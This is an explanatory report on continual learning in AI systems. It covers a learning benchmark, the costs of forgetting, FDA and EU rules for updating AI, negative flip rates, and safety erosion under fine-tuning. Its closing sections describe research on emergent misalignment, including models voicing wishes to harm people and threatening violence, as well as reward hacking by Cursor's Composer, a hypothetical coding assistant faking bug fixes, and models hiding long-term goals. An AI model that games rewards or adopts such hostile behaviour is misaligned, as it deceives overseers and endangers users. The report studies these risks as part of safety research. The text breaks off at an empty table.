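Cursor's results come from one product and one way of learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, is meant to measure more generally whether AI systems improve with experience. It covers software engineering, radio-signal monitoring, disease-outbreak forecasting, database querying, sales forecasting and poker. In each domain, a system works through a series of problems with some shared hidden structure, which it can discover only by doing them.

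In the radio task, a system reads 90 scans of a frequency band and reports which parts are occupied. Transmitters fall silent for long stretches. A system that remembers earlier scans can report a silent transmitter as dormant, while one that has only the latest scan will report its channel as free. In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure table names, with some prices in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables and changes some formats, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

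A strong model may score well without learning anything. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. If the average rewards are *r*<sub>with</sub> and *r*<sub>without</sub>, and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible, the normalised gain is

(*r*<sub>with</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>) / (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>).

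If a system scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it, its gain is 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60.

The simplest method did best. It keeps the whole history in the context window and lets the model read it. The more elaborate methods included a notepad that the model maintains, a system called Mem0 that extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, and ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code, which compacts its history as it grows, came close to the top. Grouping the results by model makes the comparison fairer:

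| Model | Method | Normalised gain (95% interval) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
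| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory, which is true of the overall ranking but not of every model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 tied with plain context on gain (though plain context earned more reward), and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad was slightly ahead. Several of the intervals overlap. Still, extra complexity and expense seem to have brought little benefit. ACE cost more than three times as much as plain context on the same model and gained less than half as much.

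The results partly support the case for learning. Experience helped every system in the table, so a system that starts afresh each time gives up some performance. But the systems often clung to early mistaken beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong, which is a fault that learning is supposed to correct. They learned almost nothing on the outbreak task, apparently because spurious correlations misled the models. The benchmark's sequences are also short, at tens of problems each, and it did not test methods that update the weights, which are closer to the practice that Patel's saxophone student needs than to notes.

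### When forgetting is right

As the database migration shows, some of what a system learns will stop being true, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants it to learn and never forget. Research on continual learning has mostly treated forgetting as a problem to prevent, but *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumes the future will resemble the past.

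They compare two extremes with the same computing budget. One learner trains on everything it has met so far, while the other resets at the start of each new task and trains only on that task. The first learner gets a head start on each new task, but its performance may suffer permanently, because weights that suit all the old tasks are a compromise and may never fit the new one perfectly.

The advantage of keeping the past, measured as the average reduction in error over a task, is then

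advantage = (δ<sub>reset</sub> − δ<sub>keep</sub>) − *I*.

Here δ is the average extra error a learner makes while it is still learning the task, and *I* is how much worse the learner that keeps everything does once both have settled. The head start saves a roughly fixed total error, *D*, so its average value shrinks as the task gets longer, while *I* stays the same. If *I* is positive, the two are equal at a task length of *N* = *D*/*I*, which Lanzillotta and colleagues call the critical task duration. With invented values of 500 for *D* and 0.05 for *I*, keeping the past helps on tasks shorter than 10,000 training steps and hurts on longer ones.

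In their experiments, keeping everything helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On photographs whose ten categories changed gradually between 2004 and 2014, the learner that kept everything averaged 68% accuracy, compared with 47% for the one that reset. On a sequence of five unrelated image collections, it averaged 43%, compared with 47% for the one that reset. On a series of robot-arm tasks ordered from easy to hard, it succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 51%. On the gradually changing photographs, giving the learners four times as long per task cut the advantage of keeping everything from about 22 percentage points to 10, as the theory predicts when *I* is close to zero.

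Infants also lose some abilities as they gain others. Dupoux and colleagues note that six-month-olds can tell monkey faces apart but lose much of this ability by nine months, after specialising in human faces. In Bosch's factories, by contrast, older configurations still run, so forgetting them would cost money. A learning system would therefore have to estimate whether it will need its older knowledge again. In a first attempt to address this, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained on a moving window of recent tasks, which outperformed both extremes under controlled drift.

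They limit their claim to cases where only performance on current work matters. That limit matters a great deal for safety. A coding assistant may go months without a request for malware, and its ability to refuse one has no value if judged by recent usefulness. Developers would have to protect such behaviour deliberately, because a rule that keeps whatever predicts the next task would not reliably preserve it.

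### Would frequent releases be enough?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei doubted that AI needs to learn on the job to do most of what people want from it, and named two existing substitutes. Training on enough varied data gives a model broader knowledge than any person has, and a context window of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. Some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code themselves, and few people complained that Claude Code lacked a year's experience at their company. Amodei thought the two substitutes together might be enough for systems at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center".

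Others outside the company agree. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive that it distracts from the simpler course of scaling up existing systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects models to transform the world even without continual learning. Lambert also worries about power. A fast, personal feedback loop owned by a company reminds him of social media feeds, and he would rather companies didn't offer one to the public.

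Patel's answer to Amodei was that code is a special case, because a codebase is a written record of what its programmers have learned. Amodei replied that this concedes the point, because where the knowledge is written down, reading it replaces six months on the job. I think Amodei was right about jobs where the knowledge is written down, and Patel was right about jobs where it isn't.

Much skilled work leaves no such record. Patel describes a biologist who spends part of the day deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner called this a textbook problem that a model could easily train for. But the training would have to suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task would need its own training. Patel accepts that it is more efficient to teach a model to use browsers and terminals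 once, centrally, than to have every copy learn for itself. The dispute is over how much of a job consists of general skills like these and how much consists of tasks specific to one workplace, like identifying the dot.

Ordinary releases look sufficient for general knowledge. New models arrive about once a month, so a developer can teach every user's assistant about a new software library without any copy learning on its own. Releases don't cover local knowledge, such as the names of one firm's database tables, because no central training run will contain it. Context and stored notes supply some of this knowledge, but nobody has yet shown on a comparable test that separate weight updates for each customer would supply more of it.

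Cursor's system is the best commercial evidence for learning from use, but it resembles the release model more than its name suggests. Composer's weights stay fixed during a conversation. The company gathers the lessons from use centrally, tests a new checkpoint and releases it, much as other developers do at longer intervals. Learning from real work is an advantage, but testing has to fit into the same five hours as the rest of the update cycle.

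## The case for planned, checked and reversible change

In Composer's five-hour cycle, Cursor tests each new checkpoint before release and withholds it from users if it fails. Some regulators and researchers would build the whole system of control around this step. They accept that deployed systems will change, but they want someone to approve the process of change as well as the product. In the notation introduced earlier, an ordinary approval covers a single state *z*. They would extend approval to the rule that produces the next *z*, including which changes the developer may make, how it will test them and how it will undo a bad one.

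Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, argue that many medical systems need checks for as long as they are in use, and that regulators should rely less on a single assessment before sale. The most developed official procedure is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Much of it formalises what careful software companies already do.

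### One update from request to release

Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, sometimes writes passwords into log files, and its developer wants to retrain it to stop. The developer starts with a change request, a short document that names the fault, the proposed change, the parts of the system it affects and the test result that would count as success. Setting the pass mark before training stops the team from choosing one afterwards to make the results look good, and the FDA asks device makers to do the same. A change request also prevents changes that nobody decided on, such as CodeBot gradually becoming more permissive. But it can't list side effects that nobody has thought of. For example, the team may not realise that a model trained to keep passwords out of logs could also stop logging the errors that programmers need.

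The retrained model then gets a new version identifier. Ideally, so does every new combination of weights, standing instructions, tools and settings. Engineers can then tell which version caused a problem, and customers can tell whether their own test results still apply. But the system may have stored very different memories for two people using the same version, and providers sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name, as OpenAI did when it repaired image understanding in GPT-6 Sol.

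The next step is regression testing, which reruns old tasks to find any that worked before an update and fail after it. CodeBot's tests would include ordinary programming, malware requests that it must refuse, and every fault the developer has already fixed. FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original version and the most recent one, which guards against slow decline. If each update may score up to two percentage points below its predecessor, ten updates could pass and still lose 20 points in total. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would cap the total loss at two points. Regression tests find failures only on the tasks they contain, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use.

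In a *staged rollout*, the developer gives the update to a small share of users first and extends it to more only if measurements stay good. Suppose programmers hold a million sessions with CodeBot every day, and the new version wrongly deletes a file in one session in 10,000. If everyone gets the update at once, about 100 people lose a file on the first day. If 1% of users get it, about one person does. The small group limits the damage but makes the fault harder to find. The developer has about a 63% chance of seeing even one deletion that day, and would have to wait three days for a 95% chance. A security hole in CodeBot's code could take much longer to detect. It might cause no trouble for months, and by then every user would have the update.

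The developer keeps monitoring after the rollout because users bring tasks that the tests didn't cover. The FDA expects manufacturers to track both safety and performance, and asks how they would notice a device getting worse for one group of patients, since a device can become less accurate for children while its average accuracy stays the same. Monitoring finds problems only after they have reached someone, and only if they affect something the developer measures. Cursor, for example, noticed Composer's falling editing rate because it was tracking edits.

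If the measurements turn bad, the developer can use *rollback*, a return to an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after a GPT-4o update passed its checks but turned out to flatter users. Rollback works best when the team has agreed in advance which measurement will trigger it, since otherwise people may argue about the evidence while the fault continues. FDA only asks manufacturers whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version. Restoring the old weights doesn't restore deleted files or remove notes that the faulty version left in a user's memory store. In CodeBot's case, restoring them would also bring back the password fault.

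Finally, the developer publishes what it changed. Customers then know when to rerun their tests, and outside researchers can connect a sudden run of failures to a particular release. For example, the FDA recommends telling users about changes through updated instructions or a version history. It also wants public summaries of the planned changes, the tests and the performance a change must reach, though companies may withhold trade secrets. A public record can include only the effects the developer has discovered, and many users will never read it.

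### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Customers have little control over most of these steps, but they can often decide when a new version reaches them. They do this by *pinning*, which means naming one snapshot in the software that calls the model. A bank that has pinned Claude Sonnet 4.5 can run Sonnet 5.5 beside it, compare the two on its own work and switch when it is satisfied. This protects the bank from an update that suits most customers but breaks something the bank depends on. However, the bank also keeps the old version's faults until it switches.

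Retirement dates limit this protection, because a customer that dislikes the successor can't go back once the old model has retired. Anthropic gave developers 61 days between announcing Sonnet 4.5's retirement and shutting it down. That may be plenty for a small software company, but it could be very short for a hospital that has to revalidate a clinical tool. Published dates help with planning, since a buyer of Claude Fable 5 can budget from the start for a replacement in June 2027 or later.

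A company that builds on OpenAI's chat-latest, instead of a pinned model, lets OpenAI decide when its product changes.

Khan and Saeed use an invented case to show the trouble this can cause in medicine. A healthcare organisation builds a patient triage tool on another company's general-purpose model. When that company retrains the model, the tool starts ranking urgent cases differently, although the healthcare organisation has changed nothing. In their sample record of the change, the organisation returns to the last validated version while it tests the new one on unseen cases, patient subgroups and the most dangerous symptoms. The plan depends on the provider keeping the old version running and on a contract that obliges it to announce changes.

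### Counting what an update breaks

A model that is more accurate overall can still fail at work that the old one did well, so a bank that compares only overall accuracy could miss these failures. Suppose the bank tries both versions on the same 1,000 tasks. The old version solves 900 and the new one solves 930, but the new one fails 60 of the tasks that the old one solved.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
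|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Sixty tasks have gone from right to wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong:

negative flip rate = 60 / 1,000 = 6%.

Another 90 tasks, or 9%, have gone from wrong to right. Subtracting the 6% that went from right to wrong gives the three-point rise in accuracy. Of the 900 tasks that used to succeed, 840 still do, or 93.3%. A customer whose products relied only on those 900 tasks would find that one task in fifteen no longer worked.

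You can't tell the number of flips from the two accuracy scores. With 900 and 930 successes, there could be anywhere from zero to 70 flips. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the new version would fail on 7% of the old successes, or 63 tasks. The example's 60 flips is close to that, so a programmer who had learned where the old version could be trusted would have to learn almost from scratch where to trust the new one.

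Some flips may come from chance, because even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, it will succeed on one run and fail on the next with probability *p*(1 − *p*). For a task it solves nine times in ten, that is 9%, so if all 1,000 tasks were like that, two runs of the same model would produce about 90 apparent negative flips, more than the update did. Testers therefore need to count the flips between two runs of the old version and see how far the update exceeds that number.

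A single rate also gives all failures equal weight. Sixty badly formatted tables would be a nuisance, but sixty new cases of the system helping with malware should stop a release. It makes sense to count flips on safety tests separately and set a much stricter limit for them.

Researchers have found several ways to train models to produce fewer flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) trained a new image classifier partly to imitate the old one, giving more weight to examples the old one had classified correctly. This preserves old successes without copying as many old mistakes. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie and colleagues (2021) found negative flips across a standard set of language tasks and reduced them through similar imitation. Combining the answers of several models also helped, though running several large models for every request would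 take much more computation.

Companies often adapt a generative language model to a specific task by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and they have to train a new adapter when the underlying model changes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found that this produced negative flips even when the training procedure for the task stayed the same. Its "compatibility adapter", which draws on both the old and the new model, cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in a move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. A cut of that size would reduce the 60 broken tasks in the example to 36, but customers would still need to test the update on their own work.

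### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In medicine, a change that makes a product worse for some people may injure them. A manufacturer in the United States therefore generally has to ask FDA for permission again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Repeating that process is slow and expensive for AI software that could improve several times a year. In 2019 FDA proposed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress gave it a specific legal basis in December 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer states which changes it may make and how it will test each one. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan. FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 with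 the same basic structure for plans.

The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes and the performance each should achieve. FDA advises keeping the list short and specific. Manufacturers also have to state how often they expect to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. It has to keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass marks beforehand. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) notes that the final text makes an exception, allowing a manufacturer to repeat a test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible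 when a machine has broken, but it could become a loophole, because a bad update with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes may affect one another and their combined effect. Two updates that are each safe alone may cause problems when combined.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points.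 The manufacturer must then show with statistical confidence that the new version detects more than 93%. If the new version passes, the manufacturer updates the instructions, tells users and releases it.

In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This could be very valuable, but the existing plan has no method for testing predictions about the future, so the manufacturer needs a new application to add or advertise this use.

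Other changes fall outside a plan for similar reasons. A skin-lesion program whose plan covers ordinary smartphone cameras can't switch to thermal cameras, and a tool for doctors can't become one for patients. Even a listed change needs a new application if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, for example by judging a ventilator program's answers against a different standard from the one it promised. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of a model. However, FDA will consider plans that include automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far these updates can go. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan can lead to seizure of the product or a court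 order.

Fibresolve, a program made by IMVARIA, has changed under such a plan. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, without invasive tests. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when those details are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), whose affiliations include IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

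The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published figures imply that the new version was right about eight of them and wrong about the other two, which gives a negative flip rate of 0.7%. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The study is therefore good evidence that the update did little harm, but weaker evidence that it helped. The plan allowed a loss of up to ten percentage points on each measure, which seems generous for a program that misses more than half the cases. Reusing the same patients makes the comparison precise, but a company that does so for every update may gradually fit its product to those 300 people.

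Few of the AI devices authorised in 2024 had plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among 168, or 16.7%, and 15 of those were in radiology. FDA's final guidance came out only in December of that year, so current use may be higher. The count also doesn't show how many manufacturers went on to use their plans. The law firm Ropes & Gray questioned whether plans would bring updates to patients sooner, given the work of preparing them, and noted that FDA had left it unclear how many changes, and of what kinds, a plan could contain. Fibresolve's plan did lead to an update.

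### The EU's rules on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar but much less detailed exemption. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in areas such as employment and education. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements.

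Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The same article allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release without a new assessment, as long as the provider determined in advance how the system and its performance may change and described those changes in the original technical documentation.

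Suppose a program ranks job applicants and retrains every month on recruiters' decisions. Its provider could describe the monthly retraining in the original documents, along with the accuracy that each new version must keep for men and women and for different age groups. Those updates would then not need a new assessment, but adapting the program to choose which employees to dismiss would require one. Article 15 adds a duty to reduce harmful feedback loops. Recruiters tend to interview the people whom the program ranks highly, so a program that learns from their choices may reinforce its own earlier bias.

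The FDA reviews each plan and explains what it should contain. Khan and Saeed point out that the AI Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. Until official standards settle the matter, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification whenever it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. The Act also requires outside review less often. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including recruitment, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no independent body has to approve the plan. Medical devices that already need outside review are an exception. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another's high-risk system, or gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose, takes on the provider's duties.

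These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). This law moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems built into regulated products, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

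According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, systems already on the market before those dates remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. A company with an old recruitment program therefore has a reason not to redesign it, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

Medical device law now creates a similar incentive. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that the cost of a possible new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell AI devices whose models stay fixed. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to that law, but the proposal was still in the legislative process in August 2026.

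### Changes that nobody foresaw

Freyer and colleagues welcome such plans but doubt they will solve the problem. A plan covers only what the manufacturer can anticipate when applying for approval, and the makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate much. A diagnostic model that learns continuously may find patterns that nobody thought to list. An AI agent that searches medical literature may give different advice as new articles appear, even if its maker changes nothing. They also note that the flexibility a plan allows in the United States depends on what the regulator will accept.

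Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, sees a further difficulty if each customer's copy learns separately, because there could be at least as many models as users and it may be hard to decide who is responsible for them. He imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company that retrains the model for insurance work, and an insurance agent whose everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to recognise it, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls the model.

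Defenders of planned change can reply that an unforeseen change is sent back for review, not forbidden. In the intensive-care example, review makes sense because a warning that a patient will soon become unstable may lead doctors to treat someone who seems well, and nobody had tested whether those early warnings were reliable enough to justify treatment. The delay does harm if the warnings turn out to be reliable, but without review, doctors would find out whether they are by using them to treat patients.

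A plan can also limit the results of change without listing every cause. The manufacturer of a device that adapts to each hospital has to decide which kinds of adaptation to allow and how well the device must perform afterwards, but it doesn't have to predict what data will arrive. The software can then reject any update outside those limits. Wilf-Townsend expects that continual learning could push regulators to control how developers allow their models to change, and limits of this kind would be one way to do that.

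This reply is convincing for an alarm, which has one main job and errors that hospitals can count. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that may both write software and discuss a diagnosis, because no list of measurements covers everything it might do. FDA appears to recognise this difficulty. In August, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains that such devices may change through their prompts, guardrails or methods of finding information as well as through the model. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That monitoring may need to include the foundation model underlying the device, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative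 AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which stresses that the discussion paper sets no policy. More monitoring would allow for unplanned changes, but some patients would encounter faults before the manufacturer found them.

CodeBot's developer could not list every change it will want to make next year, but it could promise that no update will make CodeBot refuse fewer malware requests than the original did. That promise would be harder to keep if training on harmless code can weaken a model's refusals.

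## Does further training weaken safety behaviour?

CodeBot's developer wants to train it on harmless code without making it more likely to write malware when asked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that new training can make a model forget its safety training, just as it can make it forget old skills. This can happen because refusals and skills share the same weights.

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could compromise a chat model's safety, and that harmless data could weaken it too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, among the data sets that have this effect. A company that fine-tunes a model on such data may not realise that it is changing which requests the model refuses.

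### Why refusals give way

One explanation comes from later work by Qi and colleagues, which traced much of the effect of safety training to the first few tokens of a reply. A model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. Further training can therefore undo the refusal if it makes the model more likely to open with a direct answer, even if no training example concerns anything dangerous.

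Bach and colleagues looked for the examples that do the most damage. For each training example, they computed the gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which the weights would have to move to fit that example better. Its size is

*G*<sub>i</sub> = ‖∇<sub>θ</sub> *L*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>; θ)‖,

where *L* is the model's error on question *x*<sub>i</sub> with target answer *y*<sub>i</sub>. From the 15,000 examples in Dolly they made three training sets of 3,000, one with the largest gradients, one with gradients near the median and one chosen at random. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of a set of harmful requests. Afterwards the rate was 18.4% with the large gradients, 12.7% with the random set and 5.8% with the middling ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order.

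The damaging examples contained no dangerous content, so a filter for it would have let them all through. They were mostly short-answer tasks, such as putting an item in a category, and their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middling group. Chat models tend to answer at length, so training one to give a one-word answer requires a large change. Bach and colleagues think these examples pull a model back towards its behaviour before safety training. The model's outputs did move in that direction, but the evidence from the gradients is weaker, because the correlations were modest and appeared in different parts of the two models.

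### How much behaviour changes

Safety includes more than refusal, and further training doesn't change all the other parts in the same way. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, and measured 15 behaviours, including refusal, truthfulness, bias and willingness to accept correction. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own answers when a program could verify them.

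Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by an average of five percentage points. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 shifted, 32 stayed within five points of their starting scores, and ten were too uncertain to classify. The changes ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, and improvements were about as common as declines. Reinforcement learning moved the scores by only 1.5 points on average, with three clear shifts. These results don't support a general rule that further training weakens safety, though safety and controllability were among the areas that changed most.

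Fine-tuning a model on one task after another weakens its refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Both models complied with more harmful requests after training, whatever the order. On average, compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

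The order of training mattered a great deal. Llama complied with 10.4% of harmful requests after training only on the science questions, but with 47.7% on average when those questions came last. Testing each training set separately would have missed most of this damage. Longer training on one task can also weaken safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that task accuracy and harmful compliance rose together as training continued, though more mildly on mathematics and code than on harmful data.

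### Emergent misalignment

Further training can make a model express hostility as well as become less cautious. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people and take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour across many other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weaker refusals, since a model can become easier to misuse without volunteering anything hostile.

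Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

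The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs. Those two had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, so experiments on small models may understate the risk for large commercial ones. Other researchers have produced the effect without insecure code, using bad medical advice or training that rewards cheating.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models usually learned the task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping an average of 93% of the new skill, although one run kept only 75%. But when Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they found none that gave better broad alignment at a similar error on the training task. Early stopping looks less useful against the ordinary changes that Elcock and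 colleagues measured, because many of them had already happened by the time the models learned the task.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation for the spread. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that seems to represent a kind of character. When the researchers blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a character the model could already play, rather than teaching it a long list of bad opinions.

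Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data, so measurements of it still need caution. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training could quickly reverse the damage. Most of that apparent recovery disappeared when the team controlled for response length, so developers shouldn't count on a quick repair.

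### Can small updates select for misalignment?

Betley's experiment used deliberately bad data, but hundreds of well-meant updates might also produce a bad result. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that many small changes can act like selection for misalignment.

Some invented numbers make the argument concrete. Suppose CodeBot can earn a good score either by fixing a bug or by making the bug look fixed, and that faking scores slightly better because it is quicker. If *o*<sub>0</sub> is the starting odds of faking and each round of training multiplies those odds by *s*, then after *n* rounds

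*o*<sub>n</sub> = *o*<sub>0</sub>*s*<sup>n</sup>.

If the odds of faking start at 1 to 99 and *s* = 1.05, they reach roughly 4 to 3 after about 100 rounds, which makes faking the more likely behaviour. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, this would take three weeks, and nobody would have intended it or seen anything alarming in any single update.

The calculation assumes that faking already exists and can be selected. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models competing types of AI, states that selection cannot produce an absent type unless something introduces new types. New behaviours do appear in real training. Jackson and colleagues found that Cursor's Composer had learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls, which Cursor had not intended to teach it.

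The score must also fail to distinguish good behaviour from its imitation. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) selects simulated beliefs by how aligned they appear. The outcome depended most on how closely apparent alignment tracked the beliefs' true value. When new beliefs could arise by mutation, selecting harder for apparent alignment lowered the average true value. Changing the tests over time, with no other measures, made the result worse. The study used simulated beliefs, not trained language models, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how fast it would work.

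The argument also assumes that nobody steps in, although Cursor did when Composer's editing rate fell. It further assumes that harmful changes last, but some partly reverse. Elcock and colleagues saw sycophancy increase early in training and then partly decline. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, Mistral's harmful compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task, though it stayed above its starting level.

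Even if all these conditions hold, selection may not produce the most feared kind of misalignment, in which a model behaves well only to protect a hidden long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that such a model needs extra reasoning to connect good behaviour to its hidden goal, and training may wear that reasoning away if the model never needs it. A model that simply pursues whatever earns reward doesn't need the extra reasoning. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that this simpler motive is unstable and could develop into coordinated, long-term misalignment after release, for instance through context that many copies share. That development is still a forecast, but repeated training has already rewarded behaviour that only looks good, on a small scale, at Cursor.

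### Replaying safety examples

The most obvious countermeasure is *replay*, which mixes old safety examples into the new training data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), further training on 60,000 chemistry texts raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

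Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000 examples and tested two ways of using them. One trained the model to give the safe answers supplied with the replay examples, and the other trained it to match the original model's probabilities for each token. The table shows averages over three task orders. The harmless requests were a hard test because they resembled dangerous ones.

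| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
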